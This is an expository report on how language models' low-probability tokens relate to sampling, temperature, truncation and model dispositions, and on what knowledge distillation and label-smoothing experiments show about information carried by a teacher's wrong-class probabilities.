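# What language models' low-probability tokens reveal about their dispositions, and what sampled text misses

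## Likely tokens, unlikely tokens and sampled text

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. These probabilities form the output distribution. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. The few likely tokens at a position make up the head of the distribution, and the rest make up its tail. An ordinary user sees only the sampled text, which consists of the tokens the sampler picked, and not the probabilities.

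Developers train models to refuse some requests, to admit when they do not know something, and to express certain values and avoid others. These standing tendencies are a model's dispositions, and people mostly judge them from sampled text, by sending prompts and counting how often the replies show a given behaviour. The probabilities a model assigns to possible replies contain more information than the sampled replies do. For example, a model that refuses a request ten times out of ten may have given refusal a probability of 0.9999 or of 0.9, and ten replies are too few to tell which with any confidence. Experiments are needed to determine whether this extra information bears on dispositions, and on which ones.

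### From scores to a drawn token

For each token the network outputs a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, and $T$ for the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set,

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the formula returns the probabilities as training left them. An exponential is always positive, so no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_v - z_u)/T}$, which means that temperature 2 takes the square root of every such ratio and temperature 0.5 squares it. High temperature flattens the distribution and low temperature sharpens it, but neither changes the order of the tokens.

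Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at random at a segment of length 1, which is divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The next token is the one whose piece the dart hits. The throw carries no information about language. The model sets only the lengths of the pieces, so a reader who sees only which piece was hit misses nearly all of the information the model provided.

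Most systems alter the model's probabilities before choosing a token. Greedy decoding skips random sampling and takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the set is smaller when the model is more confident. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after finding that OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote gibberish when they sampled from its full distribution. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together hold too much probability. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each position, as in Aboulalaâ's illustration, a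 text of 500 tokens will contain 15 tail tokens on average and is almost certain to contain at least one. The model conditions on each of them from then on.

Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to temperature 1, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek reports 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 0.95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the settings of their consumer products, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can see only part of the distribution. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists temperatures from 0 to 2, a bias between −100 and 100 that developers can add to any token's logit, and log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though not every model supports every option. Some recent models allow less. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any non-default temperature or top-p value,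 according to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to many providers' models.

### A refusal at 98%

Suppose a user asks for something that the developers trained the model to refuse, and only two openings are possible: one that begins a refusal, with probability 0.98, and one that begins a compliant answer, with probability 0.02. Suppose also that the opening settles the rest of the reply, which is roughly but not always true. The chance that $n$ independent draws all miss an event of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

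$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For ten draws at temperature 1, this probability is $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$. Someone who samples ten replies sees only refusals 82% of the time, and might well report that the model refuses.

A 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once in $n$ draws requires $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so $n \approx 3/p$. At the 2% rate here, that is 150 draws (149 by the exact formula). For a one-in-a-million reply, it is three million. Conversely, 150 draws without a compliant reply are grounds for thinking the rate is below about 2%, though no number of draws could justify concluding that it is zero.

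At temperature 1, the odds against the compliant opening are 49 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1, so the probability of the compliant opening rises from one in 50 to one in eight.

| Decoding rule | Compliant opening, per draw | At least once in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2% | 18% |
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% | 74% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
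| Top-k, k = 50, temperature 1 | 2% | 18% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus 0.95, temperature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then nucleus 0.95 | 12.5% | 74% |

Nucleus sampling at 0.95 never produces compliance because the refusal's probability alone exceeds the threshold, so the retained set contains a single token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) finds that top-p generally cuts too much where the distribution is already concentrated, a result it calls "particularly surprising". A firmly trained refusal produces such a distribution. The last row of the table differs because systems conventionally apply temperature before truncation. Temperature 2 lowers the refusal's probability to 0.875, below the threshold, so the retained set also includes the compliant opening.

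The two-token vocabulary makes high temperature look better than it is. Suppose we add 50,000 junk tokens that share a probability of 0.001 evenly. At temperature 1, they would hardly ever appear. At temperature 2, they take about 86% of the total, because taking square roots raises the smallest probabilities most in relative terms. An even spread is the worst case and real tails are less even, but this effect is why people seldom raise the temperature without also truncating. Truncation can still fail at extremes. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a rule based on drops between successive logits, shows rival rules admitting noise tokens after "The capital of France is" in a comparison at temperatures 1 and 5. With truncation in place, real refusals persist more often than the one in the toy example. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that, on average,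 91.9% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals at temperature 2.

### Why the tail is never empty

Part of the tail is a by-product of how models learn. Pretraining minimises a KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. In pretraining, $P$ is the training text and $Q$ is the model. As the model's probability for a token that occurs in the text approaches zero, the ratio inside the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the penalty. The sum penalises probability on tokens that never occurred only indirectly, because that probability is taken from tokens that did occur. Training therefore favours models that spread a little probability widely, which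 Aboulalaâ calls the mass-covering property.

The refusal example shows how much the direction matters. The model's own distribution is (0.98, 0.02), and its nucleus-truncated version is (1, 0). The divergence from the truncated version to the model is $\ln(1/0.98)$, or 0.02 nats, but the divergence from the model to the truncated version is infinite. The formula also weights each token by its probability under $P$, so two models can have very different tails even when the divergence between them is small. For example, cutting the probability of the compliant opening tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002, gives a divergence of only 0.028 nats from the original model to the changed one.

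Later training on human preferences doesn't eliminate unlikely replies either, at least in theory. The usual objective rewards preferred replies and penalises drift from the earlier model, measured by KL divergence. Its exact solution, as Aboulalaâ sets out, multiplies each reply's earlier probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward for that reply and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. That factor is always positive, so a disfavoured reply becomes rarer but its probability never reaches zero. Actual training only approximates this solution, so researchers have to measure, rather than derive, how much of the old behaviour survives in a given model.

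### Noise or a coherent alternative

A token with a probability of one in ten thousand may make no sense in context, or it may be the first word of a good reply that the model rarely gives. Nonsensical tokens get some probability because of the mass-covering property and because the network has limited freedom to set tens of thousands of logits independently, a constraint known as the softmax bottleneck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that dropping every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. The guarantee covers only the tokens that are kept, so the discarded ones may include good continuations too.

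Human writing is good evidence that many are not. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the set that a decoding rule keeps. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded about 18% of the human choices. Top-k with *k* = 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 each excluded about 8%, and nucleus sampling at 0.95 excluded 3.9%. These rates track the amount of probability that each rule cuts off. For example, a rule that keeps 92% of the probability excludes 8 or 9% of the human tokens. In aggregate, people write tail tokens about as often as the models' probabilities imply. This is some evidence against the idea that the tail as a whole has too much probability, although the deepest part could still have too much without it showing up in these totals.

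The clearest evidence that unlikely tokens can begin coherent answers comes from Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on answers that a program can check.) They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, begin its solutions to school maths problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn, then let it continue normally. The top token had a mean probability of 0.653, about 50,000 times the twentieth token's 0.000013. Solutions were right 87.7% of the time when they began with the top token and 85.4% of the time when they began with the twentieth. In one example the twentieth token is "Initially", which is only a slightly unusual way to start a solution.

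By the 3/p rule, it would take about 230,000 draws to see that twentieth token once. Raising the temperature to 2 increases its probability to only about 0.0018, which gives a 1.4% chance of seeing it in eight draws. A list of the top 20 log-probabilities would show it in a single query. The experiment stops at rank 20, so its results may not hold at rank 20,000. It also covers only the openings of maths solutions, where many words can serve the same purpose. Kim and No found that accuracy did fall with rank for the base version of Google's Gemma4-31B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

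The size of a token's probability only partly separates the two kinds of token. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared unlikely tokens that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait" and "however", with irrelevant ones such as "cost" and "fine". Within the low range, the useful tokens had a higher average probability, so they presume that any token below 2% of the top token's probability is noise. The probability of "Initially" is about a thousand times lower than that cutoff. "Initially" was a first word, while their tokens came in the middle of a chain of reasoning, but the comparison shows that a cutoff that works in one position can discard good alternatives in another. Tokens above such a cutoff also don't all mean the same thing. The most frequent low-probability tokens in *Filtered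 Reasoning Score* (2026) are a mix of interchangeable openers like "Okay" and "Alright" and words that signal confusion, like "misunderstood".

A better test is to put the unlikely token into the text and see what follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) does this systematically by swapping the most likely alternatives into each position of a reply, sampling many continuations from each, and comparing the outcomes. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) also uses continuations, to rule out positions where the alternatives are near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", which measures of uncertainty at a single position wrongly count as forks. In three maths problems worked through in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), reducing a small Llama model's general preference for frequent tokens promoted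 a word the model had already ranked second or third, and the model then solved the problem correctly instead of incorrectly. Three examples can't establish how often this works, but they show that the better answer was already available to the model in those cases.

### Three meanings of "the tail"

So far, "the tail" has meant the unlikely tokens at one position. It can also mean unlikely replies to a prompt, or rare prompts. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

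Any particular long text is improbable. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, the sequence that always follows it has a probability of about 1 in 2,900 after only ten tokens. It is therefore more useful to say that a reply is in the tail when all replies of its kind, such as all compliant ones, have a small total probability. Such a reply may contain no unlikely tokens, since twenty tokens in a row at 0.8 each have a joint probability of 1.2%. Conversely, if fifty different openings each have a probability of 1% and all lead to compliance, compliance is as likely as not, even though each opening is in the tail at its position. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of failures to recall facts, cites evidence that errors often arise in this way, with probability spread over several surface forms of an answer.

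*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. Over many prompts with one reply each, the chance of at least one occurrence is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, which is the earlier formula with a separate $p$ for every prompt. Suppose one model misbehaves with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, while another always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. If each receives 10,000 random prompts, each has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once. The first model's problem is present in its probabilities on any single prompt, but the second model's unlikely tokens won't reveal its problem until someone finds a prompt that triggers it. The paper forecasts such cases by extrapolating from the largest elicitation probabilities in a small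 test set.

### Readable, transmitted or needed

To say that a disposition has something to do with unlikely tokens can mean three things, each of which calls for its own test.

It can mean that the disposition is readable in the tail, so that someone who has the probabilities can learn more about it from the unlikely tokens than from the likely ones alone. Observation is enough to establish this. A researcher can compare models or prompts that agree in their likely tokens but differ in the disposition, and check whether the unlikely tokens predict the difference on held-out cases. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) gives an extreme example, which is a mathematical construction and not a trained model. The same token is the most likely at every position, so greedy output reveals nothing about how the model's text branches, but at each branching point one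 other token has a raised probability. Anyone who can choose the preceding text and read the logits can recover the hidden branches. The example shows that greedy text can lack information that the tail contains. A disposition that is readable in the tail may still appear in samples. The compliant opening with probability 0.02 is visible in the log-probabilities, and it will probably also appear at least once in 150 draws.

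A model's unlikely tokens, the tail of its distribution, may transmit a disposition to a second model trained on its outputs. Testing this requires training models, because reading the probabilities can't show it. One student model learns from the teacher's full distribution, and another learns from a copy in which the experimenters have removed or shuffled the tail but kept the likely tokens unchanged. If only the student with the intact tail picks up the disposition, the tail transmitted it. If a student picks it up from the likely tokens alone, the tail was at most one route among others. Ordinary sampled text is a poor control because it contains tail tokens in proportion to their probability. If the tail holds 3% of the probability, a million sampled tokens include about 30,000 from the tail.

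It can also mean that the disposition is tail-borne, so that changing the unlikely tokens alone would change it. To test this, one can take the model that has the disposition, alter the probabilities of the unlikely tokens while holding the likely tokens' relative probabilities fixed, and measure the behaviour again. Some versions of this are trivial. Cutting the tail during decoding leaves a refusal produced by greedy decoding unchanged, and it removes a 2% habit of complying simply because that habit was in the tail. The claim is informative when the behaviour shows up in likely text but still depends on unlikely tokens, for instance through later training. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since a model that learns from its own samples cannot learn from a token that is never sampled. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that applies only at unlikely, non-noise tokens that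 training is about to make less likely. Training then stayed stable for 3,000 steps, where other methods of keeping the model's outputs varied had collapsed, and accuracy on five maths benchmarks averaged 60.17%, an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods. However, the penalty acts on the whole distribution at those positions, so it is not a pure intervention on the tail, and it preserved mathematical exploration, which is a skill rather than a disposition.

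## Distillation and label smoothing as tests of what unlikely answers carry

The first experiments on whether unlikely outputs transmit anything from one model to another used image classifiers rather than language models. A classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits, much as a language model assigns one to each token. When it confidently recognises an image, the correct class is the head of its distribution and the wrong classes are the tail. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. Experimenters can alter the teacher's wrong-class probabilities before the student learns from them, and measure what the student fails to learn as a result.

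### What a soft label adds to a single label

In ordinary training each image comes with a hard label, which gives the correct class and nothing else. In distillation the student also learns from a soft label, which is the teacher's full set of probabilities for that image. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, combined the two in a loss that most later work still uses in some form:

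$$L = (1-w)\,H(y, q_1) + w\,T^2\, D(p_T \,\|\, q_T).$$

Here $y$ is the hard label, and $p_T$ and $q_T$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$. The term $H(y, q_1)$ is the negative log of the probability the student assigns to the correct class at temperature 1, $D$ is the KL divergence, and $w$ is the weight on the teacher term. The gradients of the teacher term shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for that.

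Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier will almost never mistake the car for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and −2.

| Training target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, temperature 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
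| Soft label, temperature 4 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |

Every photograph of a BMW gets the same hard label, but in the teacher's soft label for this one, "truck" is 400 times as probable as "carrot". That ratio would differ for another photograph, such as one of an orange car seen from a distance.

At temperature 1, however, training barely penalizes a student for failing to learn how the teacher divides probability among unlikely answers. If the student matches the teacher on "BMW" but splits the remaining probability evenly between truck and carrot, the divergence is only 0.0017 nats. At temperature 4, the same mistake produces a divergence of 0.047 nats, about 28 times as much. In the limit of very high temperature, the gradient for class $i$ approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's and teacher's logits, both centred on zero, and $N$ is the number of classes.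 An error in the carrot's logit then counts as much as an equal error in the BMW's. This may not be desirable, because the teacher's training barely constrains its most negative logits, which may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4. They took this as strong evidence that a very small student can benefit from ignoring the most negative logits.

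A student can also learn from classes drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, which is how one language model learns from another's sampled text. If the draws follow $p$, the average of $-\ln q(a)$ over drawn classes $a$ is $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that the student can't affect. The two methods therefore have the same objective in expectation, but *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that they can still produce different students when data and capacity are limited. In the BMW example, a single soft label contains the probabilities of both the truck and the carrot, while a truck would come up about once in 400 draws and a carrot about once in 160,000.

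*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with the term "dark knowledge" for the information hidden in a teacher model that distillation can pass on. Later authors mostly use the term for the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes.

### A digit the student never saw

The best-known demonstration used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. Part of the improvement came from learning the teacher's tolerance for slightly off-centre digits. The teacher had trained on shifted images, but the smaller network had not.

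Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student still made only 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes without having trained on any. Most of the errors occurred because the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that class's logit, was much too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so it recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose that value because it worked best on the test set, so the result is somewhat optimistic. When the student trained only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

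The student could learn which shapes count as a 3 only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. The teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The probability of the correct class could not have supplied this information, so the wrong-class probabilities transmitted knowledge.

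The experiment also shows that counting a model's top answers can miss distinctions the model has learned. Before the correction, the student's top answer was wrong on 133 threes, but changing one constant fixed 119 of them, so the network already distinguished those digits from the rest.

### Shuffling and isolating the wrong answers

A missing digit is an unusual case. In ordinary distillation the student has examples of every class, so the soft labels might help for some reason other than the resemblances they contain. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested this with students of the same size and design as their teachers, so that compression played no part. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the students got 16.5% of test images wrong and their teachers 17.5%, averaged over four network sizes.

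The researchers then repeated the training with shuffled soft labels. They left the probability of the teacher's top class unchanged and randomly reassigned the remaining probabilities among the other classes, so the label for a BMW might now give more probability to "carrot" than to "truck". This is close to the ideal test of transmission through the tail, because the top class's probability stays the same. Students trained on the shuffled labels averaged 17.1% errors and kept roughly 40% of the improvement, with a range from about a quarter to three fifths across the four sizes. Evidently, only part of the benefit depended on which wrong classes had the probability.

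The exact split is uncertain because results vary with the random seed. A second set of students with intact soft labels, differing from the first only in random seed, averaged 16.7%. For the smallest network, the two seeds differed by 0.66 percentage points, more than the difference between some of the conditions.

Furlanello and colleagues also tried discarding the wrong-class probabilities, training students on hard labels but giving more weight to images on which the teacher was confident. These students averaged 17.4%, hardly better than the teachers. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) tested the weighting further on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, by shuffling the confidence weights between images or replacing them with random numbers. It concluded that the teacher's confidence in its top answer is not one of the components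 that make distillation effective.

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, separated the signal algebraically. If $t$ is the correct class, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D(b^p\,\|\,b^q) + (1-p_t)\, D(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q).$$

The first term compares how teacher and student split probability between the correct class and all the others together, $b = (p_t,\, 1-p_t)$. The second compares how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes, with $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ rescaled to add up to 1. In the BMW example, the student's even split between truck and carrot is a substantial error of 0.68 nats on the rescaled distribution, but the formula multiplies it by $1-p_t$, or 0.0025, which gives the 0.0017 nats from before. The ordinary loss therefore depends less on how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes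 when the teacher is more confident in the correct one.

On CIFAR-100, training with the wrong-class term alone worked about as well as full distillation. In four pairings of teacher and student, it improved accuracy over hard labels by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 4.4 for both terms. The correct-class term alone made almost no difference in two pairings (0.02 and 0.12 points) and lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 3.9 points in the other two. The correct-class term was more useful on harder data. For example, adding it to the wrong-class term improved accuracy by 0.64 points when 30% of the training labels were noisy, but made no difference when 10% were.

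Zhao and colleagues also tried applying the wrong-class term to only half the images. Applying it to the half on which the teacher was most confident gave 74.23% accuracy, nearly the same as applying it to all of them (74.26%). The less confident half gave 73.96%. These gaps are small, but they suggest that a teacher's wrong-class probabilities remain informative when it is almost certain of the answer.

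These results show that the wrong-class probabilities are enough for most of the benefit, but not that their content is responsible for all of it. Zhao and colleagues gave the wrong-class term a weight of 1 when they used it alone, whereas the ordinary loss would multiply it by $1-p_t$. They also never shuffled the probabilities among the wrong classes. A term that only made the student spread its remaining probability more evenly could also have helped, and the 2018 results from students trained on shuffled probabilities suggest that it would.

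### Label smoothing and what it erases

Label smoothing produces soft targets without any teacher. It takes a little probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing gives every picture of a BMW a target of 0.933 for BMW and 0.033 each for garbage truck and carrot. These soft targets contain no information about which wrong class the picture resembles more.

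Label smoothing often makes a network more accurate, but *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that it also tends to make the network a worse teacher. On MNIST, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Because the two teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing, smoothing alone may not explain these differences. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that varied the amount of smoothing, students of hard-label teachers outperformed students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than those without a teacher, and sometimes did worse, even though the smoothed teachers were more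 accurate than the hard-label ones.

They explain this through the logits. Training on hard labels pushes the correct logit far above the others but lets the wrong logits differ from one another. Training on smoothed labels pushes every wrong logit towards the same distance below the correct one, which is $\ln 28$, or about 3.3, with the numbers above. The network can achieve this only by treating all images of a class alike. Müller and colleagues plotted the activity in the last hidden layer for two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. In a network trained on hard labels, the images formed broad clusters with gradations between them, so one could in principle measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing drew each class into a tight cluster and erased nearly all of that information. The network could still classify new images well because it didn't need that information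 to name the right class.

Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothed teachers are incompatible with distillation. They agreed that smoothing erases some information, but argued that it also moves similar classes further apart, which makes it easier for a student to learn to distinguish, for example, two breeds of poodle. In their view, this benefit outweighs the loss.

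Temperature explains much of the disagreement. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues tested both accounts on photographs of everyday objects and birds and on machine translation. They confirmed that students inherit the wider separation between similar classes at temperature 1. At higher temperatures, the student's representations of each class move back towards similar classes, and the advantage disappears. They recommend distilling from a smoothed teacher at temperature 1.

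This may be compatible with the CIFAR-10 result. Müller and colleagues' students learned from smoothed teachers at temperature 1 and gained nothing, but they were compared with students of hard-label teachers across a range of temperatures. A smoothed teacher may be better at temperature 1, and a hard-label teacher at a higher temperature may be better still. No one in the dispute denies that smoothing erases resemblances. They disagree about how much a student needs those resemblances to classify accurately, which appears to vary with the temperature and the task.

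### A teacher with a misleading tail

Smoothing alters a teacher's tail as a side effect. Ma and colleagues did so deliberately in *Undistillable* (2021), which introduced the "nasty teacher", a classifier that is nearly as accurate as a normal one but harms students that imitate it. They wanted to protect companies that sell access to a model, since a competitor can copy a model by distilling its outputs. Their method starts with a normal network, whose probabilities are $a$, and trains a second network, whose probabilities are $p$, to minimise

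$$H(y, p_1) - \omega\, T^2 D(p_T \,\|\, a_T).$$

The first term rewards correct answers. Because of the minus sign, the second rewards disagreement with the normal network, and the small weight $\omega$ keeps it from overwhelming the first. A network can do well on both terms by keeping the correct class most likely and giving the other classes misleading probabilities. Students that imitated these soft labels were less accurate than students that had no teacher.

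The normal teacher and the nasty one give nearly the same top answers, so the harm must have come through the rest of the distribution. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to changing the tail alone, but the training preserves the top class's rank rather than its exact probability, and a nasty teacher may also be less confident. Together with the missing 3 experiment, this result shows that wrong-class probabilities can mislead a student as well as inform it. Testing the teacher's accuracy would not reveal which effect its wrong-class probabilities will have.

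### Transfer or regularisation

A student might also benefit from soft labels without learning anything specific from its teacher. Any target that moves some probability away from the correct class discourages overconfidence, and this alone often improves performance on new data. This effect, called regularisation, would explain why shuffled soft labels still help.

The benefit of label smoothing is easy to mistake for transfer from a teacher. *SMolLM* (2026) trained small language models to write molecules as strings of symbols, and its early experiments seemed to show that distillation helped. But the teacher had been trained with label smoothing, and its soft labels were nearly uniform. The benefit disappeared when the teacher was trained without smoothing. Models trained on hard labels alone produced 98.1% valid molecules, compared with 89.3% for soft labels alone, although most of these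 results come from a single run.

The largest test of the regularisation view is *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026), which covers 4,189 models trained on images, audio and text. In most of the experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. The paper compares distillation with label smoothing, in which a uniform distribution replaces the teacher's soft labels, and with training on hard labels alone. The table shows mean accuracy over ten runs with one teacher, at the best of three weights on the soft labels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9).

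| Task | Hard labels only | Uniform target | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, augmented teacher | 64.0% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Urban sounds | 79.5% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller student | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Shakespeare, next character | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| Shakespeare, smaller student | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.5% |

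The uniform target did better than the real teacher in the first four rows, so the accuracy gain in those cases is no evidence that the student learned from the teacher's particular probabilities. The real teacher did better on ImageNet, the largest image task, and on text. The text result matters here because this report is about language models, but the text models were tiny and predicted one character at a time from a vocabulary of 65.

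Mason-Williams and colleagues also checked whether students resembled their teachers, regardless of accuracy. Where they did, the resemblance was strongest in the teachers' mistakes. On the Shakespeare text, distillation increased agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points over the best control, and agreement with its correct predictions by just over 2. TinyImageNet teachers trained on randomly distorted images had a higher training loss as a result, and distilling from them increased agreement on errors by about 12 points.

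The gradient of the loss suggests why. At temperature 1, the gradient for a wrong class $k$ is

$$(1-w)\,q_k + w\,(q_k - p_k) = q_k - w\,p_k.$$

With hard labels alone ($w = 0$), training pushes the student's probability for a wrong class towards zero. With a teacher, it pushes that probability towards $w$ times the teacher's. A teacher that gives a wrong answer a high probability therefore raises the student's probability for that answer, while a uniform target raises it equally for every wrong answer.

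The asymmetry probably arises partly because distillation can add little agreement where the teacher is right. A network trained on the same hard labels will usually be right there too, so it already agrees with the teacher. The teacher's influence is easiest to detect in its errors, where it differs most from the labels. The asymmetry still matters in practice, because a student can inherit its teacher's mistakes while its overall accuracy improves.

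In a more direct test, the researchers replaced every "the" in one teacher's training text with "tha". Given prompts that ended in "th", this teacher continued with "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Models trained without it produced "tha" about 106 times and "the" about 665 times. Students trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher produced "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, so they had learned almost all of its preference for "tha". Students trained with a weight of 0.1 learned none of it.

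None of this shows that errors pass from teacher to student through the tail. The altered teacher's most likely continuation was the error "tha", and the agreement figures count only top predictions. The gradient also suggests that the tail transfers little, because the teacher's contribution for a wrong class is proportional to the probability it gives that class and is negligible for very unlikely ones.

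In the temperature experiments, a higher temperature passed slightly more of the teacher's ranking of unlikely characters to the smaller Shakespeare student, but didn't make the student better at predicting text. With a teacher weight of 0.9, as the temperature rose from 1 to 4, the share of places in the full ranking of characters on which the two models disagreed fell from 91.1% to 87.6%. Over the same range, disagreement with the teacher's top prediction rose from 21.4% to 24.5% of cases, and accuracy fell by about one point.

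### Gains on hard tokens

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found evidence for transfer in more realistic language models. They distilled teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters into students during pretraining. Most of the students had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed still improved the student's perplexity on unfamiliar text by 3.5%. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The improvement resembles the born-again result in image classifiers.

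To locate the gains from distillation, Lu and Liu sorted about 500,000 tokens by how uncertain an undistilled model was about each one, then compared models on them. With each teacher at its best weight, perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the easiest tokens and by 4 to 12% on the hardest. Lu and Liu argue that this refutes the regularisation view, because label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where models are overconfident. However, they derived that prediction from a formula and did not train a student with label smoothing for comparison. Their successful students also tended to become less confident overall while predicting better, and smoothing could have a similar effect.

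They also sorted tokens by whether the true next token was among the ten likeliest for the undistilled model and for the teacher.

| True token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 68% | About none |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Undistilled model only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | 23% | About 10% better |

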